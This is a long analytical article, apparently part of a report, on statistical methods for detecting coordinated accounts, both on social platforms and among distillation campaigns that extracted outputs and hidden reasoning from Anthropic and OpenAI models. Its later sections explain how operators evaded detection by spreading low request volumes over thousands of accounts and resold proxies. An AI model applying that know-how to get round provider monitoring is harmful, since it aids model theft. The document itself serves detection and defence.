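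Half of the in-step accounts' shared movement went into the day effect because those accounts were half of the log. If the average of the other accounts stays level, the day effect absorbs a fraction of the group's shared movement equal to the group's share of all accounts. For a group of 4,000 accounts out of 100,000, 4% of the movement goes into the day effect and the other 96% into the group-by-day term.

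The group-by-day term is the one that matters for detecting coordination. The effect of an outage or a public holiday goes mostly into the day term, and the effect of one customer's deadline goes into the residual. When 4,000 accounts double their use on a Tuesday while other customers carry on as usual, nearly all of the increase has to go into the group-by-day term.

Travel researchers have come close to this model but haven't quite needed it. Chikaraishi, Zhang and colleagues used the six-week Mobidrive diary to estimate separate components for individuals, households, time and place, as well as the variation within each individual. Pas and Sundar included a household term, but it compares households' averages over the whole diary, so it would be the same for a couple who always go out together as for a couple who take turns staying in with the children.

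### The variance of a total

A provider can also add up a group's requests and see how much the total varies. If n accounts each have a variance of s², and the average correlation between pairs of accounts is r, then

variance of the total = n × s² × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula adds the variances of the n accounts and the covariances between them. Each account is paired with n − 1 others, and each pairing contributes r × s² on average. If the accounts are unrelated, r is 0 and only n × s² is left.

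Each account in the invented logs has a variance of 20 ÷ 4 = 5. In the in-step log, the average correlation between accounts, r, is 1, so the variance of the total is 4 × 5 × (1 + 3 × 1) = 80. In the staggered log, r is −⅓, so the variance of the total is 4 × 5 × (1 − 3 × ⅓) = 0 and the total never changes.

In a large group, even a tiny correlation between accounts greatly increases the variance of the total. With 4,000 accounts and a correlation of 0.01, the bracket is 1 + 3,999 × 0.01, so the variance is about 41 times what it would be for independent accounts. If each account averages 100 requests a day with a standard deviation of 50, the total averages 400,000 requests a day. Its standard deviation is about 3,200 if the accounts are independent and about 20,000 if they are correlated at 0.01.

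Comparing accounts two at a time could not reveal that correlation, because over 30 days the measured correlation between two unrelated accounts is typically about 0.19 above or below zero by chance.

Honest customers can easily be correlated at 0.01 too, because they share weekdays, outages and model releases. A total with 41 times the variance expected from independent customers is therefore weak evidence of coordination until the provider has compared it with totals over the same days from other groups of the same size and customer type.

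Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, makes this comparison by dividing the variance of a group's total by the sum of the accounts' own variances. The ratio is about 1 for independent accounts, higher for accounts that are busy at the same time, and lower for accounts that take turns. It is 80 ÷ 20 = 4 for the in-step log and 0 for the staggered log. Ecologists use the same ratio for species that share a habitat. In *A new variance ratio metric to detect the timescale of compensatory dynamics*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain that a low value means some populations grow as others shrink.

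Khilar applied the ratio to the number of requests in progress from moment to moment, rather than to daily counts. If eight copies of a program share 40 API keys, and each copy waits for an answer before sending its next request, individual keys go in and out of use but the number in use stays close to eight. If each copy is busy 80% of the time and picks its keys at random, the ratio is about 0.2. In one live test, groups of 40 simulated human users averaged 1.004, while a group of keys that shared one set of workers scored 0.075.

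The group-by-day term misses this kind of turn-taking. Suppose that, at the company with 4,000 accounts that take turns sending 5,000 requests each, exactly 200 accounts are active on each of 20 days. The group sends a million requests every day, so there is no shared rise or fall for the term to detect. If 4,000 unrelated customers had each chosen one of those days at random, the daily total would have varied by about 7%, so a total that hardly changes is a reason to look more closely.

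### One honest heavy account

If we add a fifth account to the in-step log, for an honest customer who sends 100, 100, 100 and 500 requests, the overall average rises from 5 to 44.

| Part | Sum of squares | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Between accounts | 121,680 | 50.3% |
| Within the heavy account | 120,000 | 49.6% |
| Within the four in-step accounts | 80 | 0.03% |
| Total | 241,760 | 100% |

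The split now looks ordinary, with an intraclass correlation of 0.41, close to the 0.44 that Pas and Koppelman found for trips in Reading. Nearly all of that correlation comes from the heavy account. The four accounts could use their 20 requests each in almost any way without noticeably changing these figures.

Subtracting a day effect makes matters worse. The heavy account's 500 requests pull the day 4 average up to 104.8, which is 60.8 above the overall average. Account 1 sent 6 requests that day, one more than usual, but after the subtraction it appears to be about 60 below normal. The other three small accounts appear to drop by the same amount. They would have seemed to fall together even if their activity had been staggered, so the correction can make unsynchronized accounts look synchronized.

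Real logs are at least this lopsided. Khilar took three separate hours from the Chutes trace that Nixon and colleagues published. Each hour had between 1,611 and 3,069 accounts active enough to analyse, but the ten largest sent between 77% and 87% of the requests, so a split of the raw counts would mostly describe those ten.

Taking logarithms raises the four in-step accounts' share of the total from 0.03% to about 9%. A more thorough remedy is dividing each account's deviations by its own standard deviation before comparing accounts, so that heavy accounts count no more than light ones. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, also by Khilar, does something similar with prompt topics. It removes the week's common drift, scales every account to the same length and discards each account's comparison with itself, leaving only the similarities between accounts.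 This version still detected many campaigns after two related detectors stopped finding any.

### Unknown groups and innocent ones

In the eight-account example, the provider already knew which accounts formed a group. Providers usually don't know this, and finding it out is most of the problem.

Searching for groups in the same data used to test them produces false ones. A provider with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs to compare. If every account behaved independently and daily counts followed a normal distribution, about 280 of those pairs would have a correlation above 0.8 over 30 days. Real counts don't fit a normal distribution so neatly, and they share a weekly cycle, so the actual number would be far higher. Similarly, if an analyst groups the accounts that rose most on Tuesday, their shared rise that day isn't evidence of coordination, because it is how they were chosen.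 The provider has to choose its groups using one period, or other evidence such as payment details, and test them on usage data that played no part in the choice.

The search is much easier when a few members are already known. Khilar added simulated groups to the three hours of real traffic, and a search that started with no suspects did not reliably find any of them. When the search started from a fifth of a group's accounts, it ranked a remaining member above an unrelated account at least 94% of the time for four of the simulated groups. One of those four represented a legitimate company that spread its work over ten of its own keys, and the timing method classified it the same way it classified a campaign.

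That company illustrates a general limit of the group-by-day term, which measures whether accounts moved together. Honest accounts often do, like those of the programmers whose requests all doubled when a new coding model came out. Khilar's earlier study of prompts had the same problem. When honest users ran a standard set of maths questions from three or ten accounts, the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

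A single organisation may also control every account without using them on a common schedule. If people in its different offices use the accounts whenever they need them, the daily counts may be no more correlated than those of unrelated accounts. The group-by-day term will then be small and the ratio will be close to 1.

### Accounts that are too alike, or one that changes too much

The two original parts can still give a provider reasons to investigate, particularly when one of them is far from what chance would produce.

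In both invented logs, the difference between accounts was exactly 0. Dealing the same 16 counts to the four accounts at random would give a between-account part that averages 16 of the 80. Putting 0 into the formula for between-account variance gives −1.67. Analysts usually treat a negative estimate as zero because a variance can't be negative, but here it is a sign that the accounts are more alike than independent accounts should be.

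Khilar found this in real traffic. In one hour of the Chutes trace, 46 accounts each completed between 183 and 191 requests, nearly all to the same model. The standard deviation across these accounts was about 2 requests, whereas assigning the requests at random would have produced about 14. The most likely explanation is a program that works through a list of accounts, giving each new request to the next one. The timing of the requests also supports this. Another hour contained a similar group of 56 accounts.

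Neither finding shows that anyone broke a rule. Khilar couldn't see who ran the accounts, and an open platform may allow this kind of work sharing. In a third group, 16 accounts each sent exactly 273 requests at the same moments, each account to a different model. That looks like somebody comparing 16 models on the same questions. Unrelated customers can also have equal counts. Agents that check a mailbox every five minutes all make the same number of checks a day, and customers who reach the same daily usage limit all have the same total.

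Unusually large variation within one account has just as many possible causes. The heavy account's jump from 100 requests to 500 could come from a stolen key, a legitimate new project, or a rotation in which accounts take turns sending requests. If it was a rotation, other accounts should have gone quiet as this one became busy, which the provider can check in the request counts.

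## Social platforms: measuring similarity between accounts

The group-by-day term can show whether usage in a group of accounts rose and fell together, but someone has to propose the group first. Social media companies have searched for unknown groups for more than a decade, because an operator with thousands of fake accounts can make a product or a politician look popular. The companies measure how similar accounts are to one another, which can reveal a group even when no single account looks unusual.

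*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of the method. An analyst first chooses traces, which are records of behaviour that independent people would seldom have in common, such as the times of posts, the links and images in them, their wording or the network addresses they came from. The analyst then drops accounts with too little activity to judge and scores the similarity of each remaining pair, giving less weight to anything that many people share. The analyst keeps only the most similar pairs. Accounts that these pairs connect, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster, which people then inspect to find out what it is.

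### Three accounts and five links

Suppose a platform has 10,000 accounts, and three of them share the following links in one week.

| Link | Accounts sharing it | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election results | 5,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Football score | 2,000 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Weather forecast | 2,000 | – | Yes | – |
| Cake recipe | 2,000 | – | – | Yes |
| Little-known blog | 2 | Yes | Yes | – |

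The Jaccard similarity, a common measure of set overlap, divides the number of items that both accounts have by the number that at least one has. P and Q share two of four links, so they score 0.5. P and R also score 0.5, while Q and R score 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.4, the analyst would connect P to both Q and R, and all three would be in one cluster even though Q and R share only the election results.

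If people chose links independently, two given accounts would both share the election results 25% of the time. They would both share the blog about once in 25 million times. The blog should therefore count for much more. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, weight each item by

ln(1 + N ÷ n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. The election results get a weight of 1.1, the three links with 2,000 sharers get 1.8 each, and the blog gets 8.5. Adding up weights instead of counting links changes the scores:

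| Pair | Plain score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.50 | 9.6 ÷ 13.2 = 0.73 |
| P and R | 0.50 | 2.9 ÷ 13.2 = 0.22 |
| Q and R | 0.20 | 1.1 ÷ 15.0 = 0.07 |

Now only P and Q pass the cut-off. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a steeper discount, 1 ÷ (n − 1), so the blog counts for 1 and the election results for 0.0002. It also gives less weight to a match the further apart in time the two accounts acted.

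One rare match is still weak evidence of coordination. Every link shared by exactly two accounts produces a pair like P and Q, and a large platform has many such links. P and Q may just have shared a mutual friend's blog post. Repeated rare matches are harder to explain innocently, which is one reason analysts require a minimum amount of activity.

### SynchroTrap at Facebook and Instagram

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the largest published use of this approach, a system called SynchroTrap that Facebook ran on its own site and on Instagram. SynchroTrap stores each action as an account, a time, and either the network address the action came from or its target, such as a liked page. Actions by two accounts match if they have the same address or target and occur within a set time of each other, such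 as an hour. The two accounts' similarity score is the Jaccard similarity of their actions over about a week.

Cao and colleagues chose addresses and targets because an operator cannot easily vary either. Machines and addresses cost money, and a customer who buys fake likes wants them on a particular page by a particular date. The choice also made the search computationally practical, since the system had to compare only accounts that shared an address or target.

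In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. In the table, precision is the share of flagged accounts that were malicious.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
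| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook's security team estimated these figures by inspecting random samples, whose sizes the paper doesn't give. Even at this precision, the system would have wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts in the month, nearly all of them for liking pages or following on Instagram. Nobody could measure how many malicious accounts it missed. In the cases Cao and colleagues could compare, Facebook's other tools hadn't caught at least three-quarters of the accounts the system flagged.

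The high precision depends partly on ignoring small clusters. The security team set a minimum of 200 accounts because almost all accounts in clusters above that size turned out to be malicious. With this minimum, the method doesn't flag a class of 30 pupils who open the same page when their teacher asks them to, but it also misses an operator with 150 accounts.

Many of the flagged accounts belonged to victims. Among the accounts the team reviewed for installing apps, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking their owners, while 29% were fake. Correctly linking an account to an attack therefore doesn't show that its owner took part. Facebook allowed for this by making large groups of accounts pass a test meant to stop automated programs, and by cancelling only the actions that matched those of the rest of the cluster.

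### Five coordination networks

Pacheco and colleagues worked from outside the companies, mostly with public posts, and tried a different trace in each of five Twitter datasets.

| Trace | Accounts in the data | Accounts linked if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | 1.5 million | They used the same name at different times | 7,879 linked accounts, including a group of 722 that shared 181 names |
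| Images about the Hong Kong protests | 2,945 | Their similarity was in the top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Hashtags before the 2018 US midterms | 59 million | They posted the same sequence of five or more in a day | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group | 11,669 | Their similarity was in the top 0.5% | Clusters for and against the group |
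| Timing of posts about cryptocurrencies | 887,239 | Their similarity over half-hour slots was in the top 0.5% | Apparent price manipulation, spam and advertising |

They checked the results by reading the posts in the clusters. For images, retweets and timing, they also labelled accounts by hand to estimate precision. Precision was high for retweets but low for timing, because many of the synchronised posts had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies. They couldn't calculate how many accounts they had missed, because there was no complete list of the campaigns' accounts.

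Pacheco and colleagues ran a bot-detection tool on three of the datasets. In two of them, it rated most of the coordinated accounts as human-like, so it would have been a poor substitute for measuring similarity between accounts.

On the day shown in detail, the largest hashtag cluster had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at the president in favour of stricter gun laws whenever somebody died in a shooting. Its users may well have been sincere campaigners who had agreed to let it post for them.

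### Acting together without deceiving anyone

The gun-control cluster shows the main weakness of judging accounts by their similarity. Activists agree on a hashtag, fans share a new video within minutes, and a company team posts the same announcement from the same office. These people are acting together, so the method correctly links their accounts, but the link isn't evidence of harm or deception. Pacheco and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish intent or authenticity.

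*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, treats deception and harm as independent and points out that some coordination is inauthentic but harmless. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had good results detecting coordination but only limited success telling harmless cases from harmful ones.

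Many researchers compare the similarity between two accounts with what they would expect by chance. Silva and colleagues list every use of an item, with the account in one column and the item in another. Shuffling the item column randomises which accounts used which items, while keeping each account as active and each item as popular as before. Their method approximates many such shuffles and counts how often a pair of accounts is at least as similar as in the real data.

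In data on an operation from Cuba, two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that score less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the busier pair. Busy accounts use so many popular items that they look alike by chance. For the same reason, a provider that applied one fixed similarity cut-off to AI accounts would probably link its heaviest honest customers to each other.

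Researchers can also use ordinary accounts as the comparison. An earlier study had reported strategic interaction among the influence operations of 13 states. In *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025) compared such operations with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. They ran 197 tests and found no significant evidence of coordination between states. Accounts run from Qatar had seemed closely connected to those run from Egypt and the UAE, but the test of their retweets gave a p-value of 0.49.

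Comparing accounts' similarity with what chance would produce helps a platform clear people who merely happen to behave alike, but not activists, who act together far more than chance would explain. To judge whether a coordinated group is doing anything wrong, the platform needs separate evidence that somebody broke a rule, such as stolen photographs, false identities or links to malware. LinkedIn, for example, first grouped accounts that shared characteristics and then judged separately whether each group was benign or malicious, according to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016).

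### Tests on known campaigns

Newer studies can measure what the older ones missed, because Twitter published data on accounts it had attributed to state operations. Silva and colleagues tested their method on nine operations, with 152,000 accounts including ordinary users. On average, their best version ranked a random campaign account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one about 75% of the time. The figure was close to 100% for a Venezuelan operation but 34% for an Iranian one, which is worse than guessing. Their minimum-activity rules removed half of the campaign accounts and left only about 10,000 accounts to rank. If an operator keeps every account quiet, the method may therefore never rank any of them.

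Results depend heavily on the choice of trace. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 operations. The best method, on a measure that rewards large and accurate clusters, combined four kinds of trace with their timing. Counting shared retweets alone came last, since a campaign that works through hashtags may leave no sign in its retweets.

Similarity in timing also depends on how close together two actions must be to count as a match. *Setting the clock* (Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi, 2026) tested time windows from ten seconds to a day on 14 campaigns. Short windows detected tightly synchronised accounts but missed slower campaigns, while long windows also linked people who had independently come across the same popular post.

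Researchers can also define chance in different ways. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tried four definitions on the same 26 operations. The simplest allows only for the period in which people were using a feature such as hashtags, while the strictest also allows for how quickly each item spread. A campaign should be easy to detect in 84% of cases under the simplest definition, but in only 36% under the strictest.

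They also found that a tight cluster is weak evidence of a campaign. In 77 of the 81 cases where their calculations implied that the campaign could not be detected, their search still returned an unusually dense cluster. These clusters typically contained almost none of the campaign's accounts.

Their best result for a single kind of trace was a median F1 score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to the campaign with the share of the campaign's accounts that were flagged, and a perfect score is 1. However, they gave the method the number of campaign accounts to look for, which a platform wouldn't know. The definition of chance that worked best considers only the period in which each account was active. They take its success as a sign that the labelled accounts weren't hiding among ordinary users. Campaigns that escaped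 discovery aren't in the data.

### What gave an AI-powered botnet away

Language models let an operator give every account different text. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early case, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT and mainly promoted cryptocurrencies.

Yang and Menczer found a group of coordinated Twitter accounts because some of them had posted ChatGPT's refusals by mistake. They searched for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT used when it refused a request, and found it in posts from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. Several of the others kept linking to the same three websites, so the researchers collected every account that linked to those sites. The operator had registered all three sites within two days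 of each other, and the sites shared a network address.

The accounts also behaved as a group. They averaged about 14 followers each inside the network, and this number varied far less than follower counts usually do. The chance that one account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among other accounts that had posted the telltale phrase. Those other accounts are a sensible comparison group because their users shared an interest in AI.

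Tools that judged accounts one at a time did badly. A well-known bot detector rated nearly all the network's accounts as human. A detector of AI-written text, set to the cut-off that had worked best on a balanced test set, flagged 41% of 1,986 random Twitter accounts. When Yang and Menczer checked the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. They concluded that coordination patterns could reveal the network, but they measured those patterns after they had already found it through the websites. They didn't test whether they could have used the patterns to find it among millions of other accounts.

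A more careful operator would be harder to catch. For *TeleTwin* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted AI-written campaigns into 1.07 million real messages from 195 Telegram channels. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or synchronized posting failed once the messages were reworded, posted without links or staggered. Comparing meaning instead of wording detected loud campaigns, even across languages, but missed quiet ones. Its false positives were also unevenly spread across channels with different political views.

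### Which traces an AI provider has

Some of these traces have close equivalents in AI logs, while others depend on the public side of social media.

| Trace | Equivalent in an AI log | Honest accounts that may share it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of posts | Timing of requests | Scheduled agents, customers reacting to a new model |
| Repeated wording or hashtags | Prompt templates | Users of the same coding tool, students on one course |
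| Network address at login | Network address of requests | Offices, universities, VPN users |
| Payment, seldom available for free accounts | Shared cards or billing details | Departments of one company |
| Page liked or link shared | None | – |
| Followers and public replies | None | – |

Discounting common items is just as useful for prompts. If 20,000 of a provider's 100,000 accounts use the same coding tool, the tool's opening instructions get a weight of 1.8, while a template that appears in only 40 accounts gets 7.8. Those 40 accounts could belong to one operator collecting answers, or to students whose lecturer gave them all the same exercise. The provider would have to look at what the prompts ask for and whether other evidence shows a breach of its rules.

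Timing is weaker evidence in an AI log because requests have no public target. It is striking if 500 accounts follow the same obscure Instagram user within an hour, but 500 accounts that send requests to the same popular model within an hour are doing what thousands of other customers do. To get a similarly specific match, the provider has to combine timing with a rare template, a payment link or a network address. Shared addresses also need to be given less weight, since Cao and colleagues found that a few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users a day.

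Timing scores can also fail to group accounts that take turns. In a simulation by Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, their method split such accounts into two clusters when it used one kind of action, but put them back together when it used other kinds as well. The company whose 4,000 accounts each work on one of 20 days would look like 20 unrelated groups of 200. A shared payment card or billing address could join those groups, and AI providers already use such links to trace accounts to their owners. But the public request traces omit these details, so outside researchers can't test how well the links work or how many honest customers they connect.

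## Distillation campaigns against Anthropic and OpenAI models, 2025–2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI accused several Chinese AI companies of using thousands of accounts to collect their models' output. The announcements don't include the underlying logs, but they contain the most detailed public figures on how operators spread misuse over many accounts. Neither company mentions separating within-person from between-person variation in its logs, as transport researchers do.

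The NSA, CISA and FBI say the distillation of American models began by late 2024, and they name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They say Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun were distilling versions of Claude in late 2025. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that a single campaign sent more than 100,000 requests to Google's Gemini, about as many as a customer can legitimately submit to Anthropic in one batch.

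### Three campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, so the accounts broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence Anthropic describes |
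|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies | Identical patterns, coordinated timing, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, use of tools and computers | Request metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

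DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but its accounts were the most visibly coordinated. They sent synchronised traffic, which Anthropic interpreted as the operator spreading work over many accounts (load balancing) to get answers faster, keep going if one account failed and avoid detection. The accounts also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A lab can train its own model by rewarding answers that score well.

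Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types and reached Claude by several routes. Anthropic says this variety made the campaign harder to recognise as one operation. Comparing each account only with others of its type protects honest customers, but a provider that does so might never compare Moonshot's accounts across types.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

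A provider that tracked only the number of requests per day could miss such a switch. Suppose 1,000 accounts each send 100 requests a day to the old model. Half of the traffic moves to the new model if every account sends 50 of its requests there, or if 500 accounts send all of theirs. Either way, each account still sends 100 requests a day. To see the switch, the provider has to count the requests to each model separately. Anthropic doesn't say which of the two patterns it saw.

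Honest customers also switch models on release day, so the switch is better evidence of coordination if the provider has already linked the accounts in another way, such as by payment method, and they switched together much more than other customers doing similar work. Release-day switching is useful as evidence because the provider chooses the date, and an operator who wants answers from the newest model as soon as possible has to react to it.

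### Resold access

According to Anthropic, the labs reached Claude through commercial proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these accounts are included in its total of 24,000.

Mixing a lab's requests with other traffic makes them hard to find in any one account. Suppose an account in the network sends 1,000 requests on an average day, with a standard deviation of 150, and 50 of those requests come from a lab. If the lab stops, the daily average falls to 950, only a third of a standard deviation below normal. A new task or an unusual hour would also attract little attention, as it would in any account that serves many people.

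When a lab uses a proxy network, the lab decides what to ask and the reseller decides which account sends each request. If activity on the accounts rises and falls together, or the accounts take turns, the pattern may reveal the reseller's software without showing which of its customers, if any, are distilling. One network could serve several competing labs as well as people who only want a chatbot that isn't sold in their country.

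Banning accounts one by one does little harm to such a network. Just Security reports that new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. The new accounts have no usage history, so a personal baseline is of little use for detecting them.

Anthropic responded partly by strengthening its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it describes as the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks also affect honest applicants. A university researcher who wants to send 5,000 test questions in an afternoon may now have to prove who she is first, although that proof would also help her if her usage later looked suspicious.

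The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations", and services that combine many models and automatically hide details about who is sending requests. They also say Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When one route is blocked, software switches the requests to another. An account that suddenly stops sending requests may therefore belong to a campaign that has moved to another provider.

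### The campaign of spring 2026

Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba became public four months after Anthropic's first announcement. AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a letter that Anthropic sent on 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. In it, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic knew of no larger campaign of this kind against its models.

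The campaign ran for 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June, and collected about 640,000 exchanges a day, or only 26 per account. A developer using a coding agent can easily send more than that in a morning. The sessions that Zhu and colleagues logged averaged about 83 steps, so the average account's total for the whole campaign, about 1,150 exchanges, roughly equals 14 such sessions.

### Four requests per account

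OpenAI's figures for a campaign in July 2026 are far lower still. The operators were trying to obtain the models' hidden reasoning, the working notes a model writes before its final answer. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of these notes.

According to Johnson's CyberScoop article *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. It grew slowly until 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted what OpenAI called a "relevant extraction pattern". By 28 July, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the operation. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports more than 4,000 users on those two days and notes that the 16,000 requests were attempts, not successes.

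The average was therefore at most about four requests per user over two days. A volume limit would have to be four or lower to flag the average user, and anyone who asks a chatbot a question and three follow-ups would reach it. If 10 million honest people did so in the same two days, the provider would have to investigate about 2,500 honest users for every suspicious one. A limit of 100 would spare many of the honest users but could catch at most 160 of the 4,000 suspicious users, because 160 users with 100 requests each would account for all 16,000 requests.

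Comparing an account with its own baseline doesn't help either. For the small insurer whose daily requests have a standard deviation of 400, four extra requests would raise the score by 0.01. Four requests are also too few to show whether two accounts tend to be busy at the same time. These four are only the requests that fitted the pattern. If the users sent ordinary requests as well, the suspicious ones would be even harder to see in a daily count.

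OpenAI could count these requests because they shared a distinctive feature. A request that honest customers almost never make can be good evidence of coordination even if each account makes it only a few times, just as two social media accounts are more likely to be coordinated if they both post an obscure link than if they both post a popular one. But the provider first has to recognise the request, and request times and token counts alone are unlikely to be enough for that.

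A rare request also doesn't prove that one operator controlled all the accounts. OpenAI is unsure whether all the activity was related. If someone had posted the technique online, thousands of people might have tried it a few times each, which would produce much the same average. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so the operators weren't the only people to find one.

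The operators may have been satisfied with few requests per account because hidden reasoning is especially valuable for training. In an experiment that 日本時事新聞 describes, OpenAI trained two copies of one model on the work of a more capable model, one on the full reasoning and the other on the summaries that customers see. At the highest length limit, the copy trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on one cybersecurity test and 38.4% on another, compared with 26.2% and 30.6% for the copy trained on summaries. At a much lower limit, however, the copy trained on summaries did better on the first test, by 18.0% to 13.6%.

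### What the averages hide

| Campaign | Period | Requests or exchanges | Accounts or users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Not published | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Alibaba | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 |
| OpenAI case, busiest days | 2 days | 16,000 | More than 4,000 | At most about 4 |

The Claude averages cover whole campaigns, while the OpenAI average covers only one kind of request on two days. The roughly 170-fold difference between the OpenAI average and the first row therefore doesn't show that the operators in the OpenAI case were more cautious. They might have sent many other requests or used the same accounts for several weeks.

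An average can combine very different campaigns, even within one row. If Moonshot's "hundreds" of accounts means fewer than 1,000, each of them averaged at least 3,400 exchanges, about five times the average for the three companies together. The DeepSeek and MiniMax accounts, taken together, must then have averaged fewer than 600. Anthropic didn't publish the number of accounts for either company, so their averages can't be calculated separately.

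Individual accounts may differ even more. Suppose 240 of the 24,000 accounts sent half of the 16 million exchanges. Those 240 would average about 33,000 each and the rest about 340, but the published average would still be about 670. A volume limit could then flag the 240 accounts and stop half of the campaign, whereas it would flag none if every account had sent about 670.

The totals limit how many accounts could have been very busy. In the Alibaba case, fewer than 2,900 accounts could have sent 10,000 or more exchanges each, because 2,900 such accounts would exceed the reported total. Nearly nine in ten accounts must therefore have stayed below 10,000 exchanges over the 45 days, and many legitimate businesses exceed 10,000 within a week.

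The averages also don't show how long each account lasted. The figure of 26 exchanges a day assumes that all 25,000 accounts were active throughout. If each lasted nine days before Anthropic banned it or the operators abandoned it, only 5,000 were active at any one time, and each sent 128 exchanges a day but had only nine days of history. To know which methods could have worked, a provider needs the number of active accounts on each day, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published.

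### Sorting the evidence

The signals that Anthropic and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe can be sorted by the comparison that a provider has to make.

| Signal | Comparison | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden move to a new model | Within-account, and shared if many accounts move together | Requests per model |
| Maximum use from the first day | Between-account | Daily counts, account age |
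| Use out of proportion to the subscription | Between-account | Counts, subscription type |
| Heavy use concentrated on a few tasks | Between-account | Text, or a label for each request |
| Variations of one prompt in many accounts | Shared | Text, or a fingerprint of it |
| Coordinated timing | Shared | Request times |
| Common payment methods | Shared | Billing records |
| Matching metadata or infrastructure | Shared | Network and account records |

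When an account runs at maximum use from its first day, the provider has no earlier usage to compare it with, so it can only compare the account with how other new customers start. This makes the signal a between-account one, even though it concerns one account's behaviour over time. An honest company that moves a finished product from another AI provider may also start at full volume.

Repeated prompts can belong to either of two rows in the table, depending on how many accounts send them. An account that sends the same template 5,000 times differs from other customers, but honest evaluations produce the same pattern. When hundreds of accounts send variations of the template, as in Anthropic's data-analyst example, the repetition is something the accounts have in common.

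The only within-account signal in the table is the move to a new model, and Anthropic reported that for MiniMax's traffic as a whole, not for individual accounts. Comparing an account with its own past is the natural way to detect a stolen key, but it plays almost no part in the published evidence on these campaigns. Most of the signals that helped to link accounts or name a company were features that accounts shared, and splitting variability into within-person and between-person parts measures none of them. Adding a group term would capture coordinated timing, but not a shared payment card.

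The companies may still use personal baselines. They have good reason to keep some methods secret, since an operator who knows what the provider measures can try to avoid it. OpenAI told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

### What the US agencies recommend

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. The agencies want companies to monitor new accounts that go straight to maximum use, accounts with high use for their subscription, and "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", meaning traffic on the scale of a large business.

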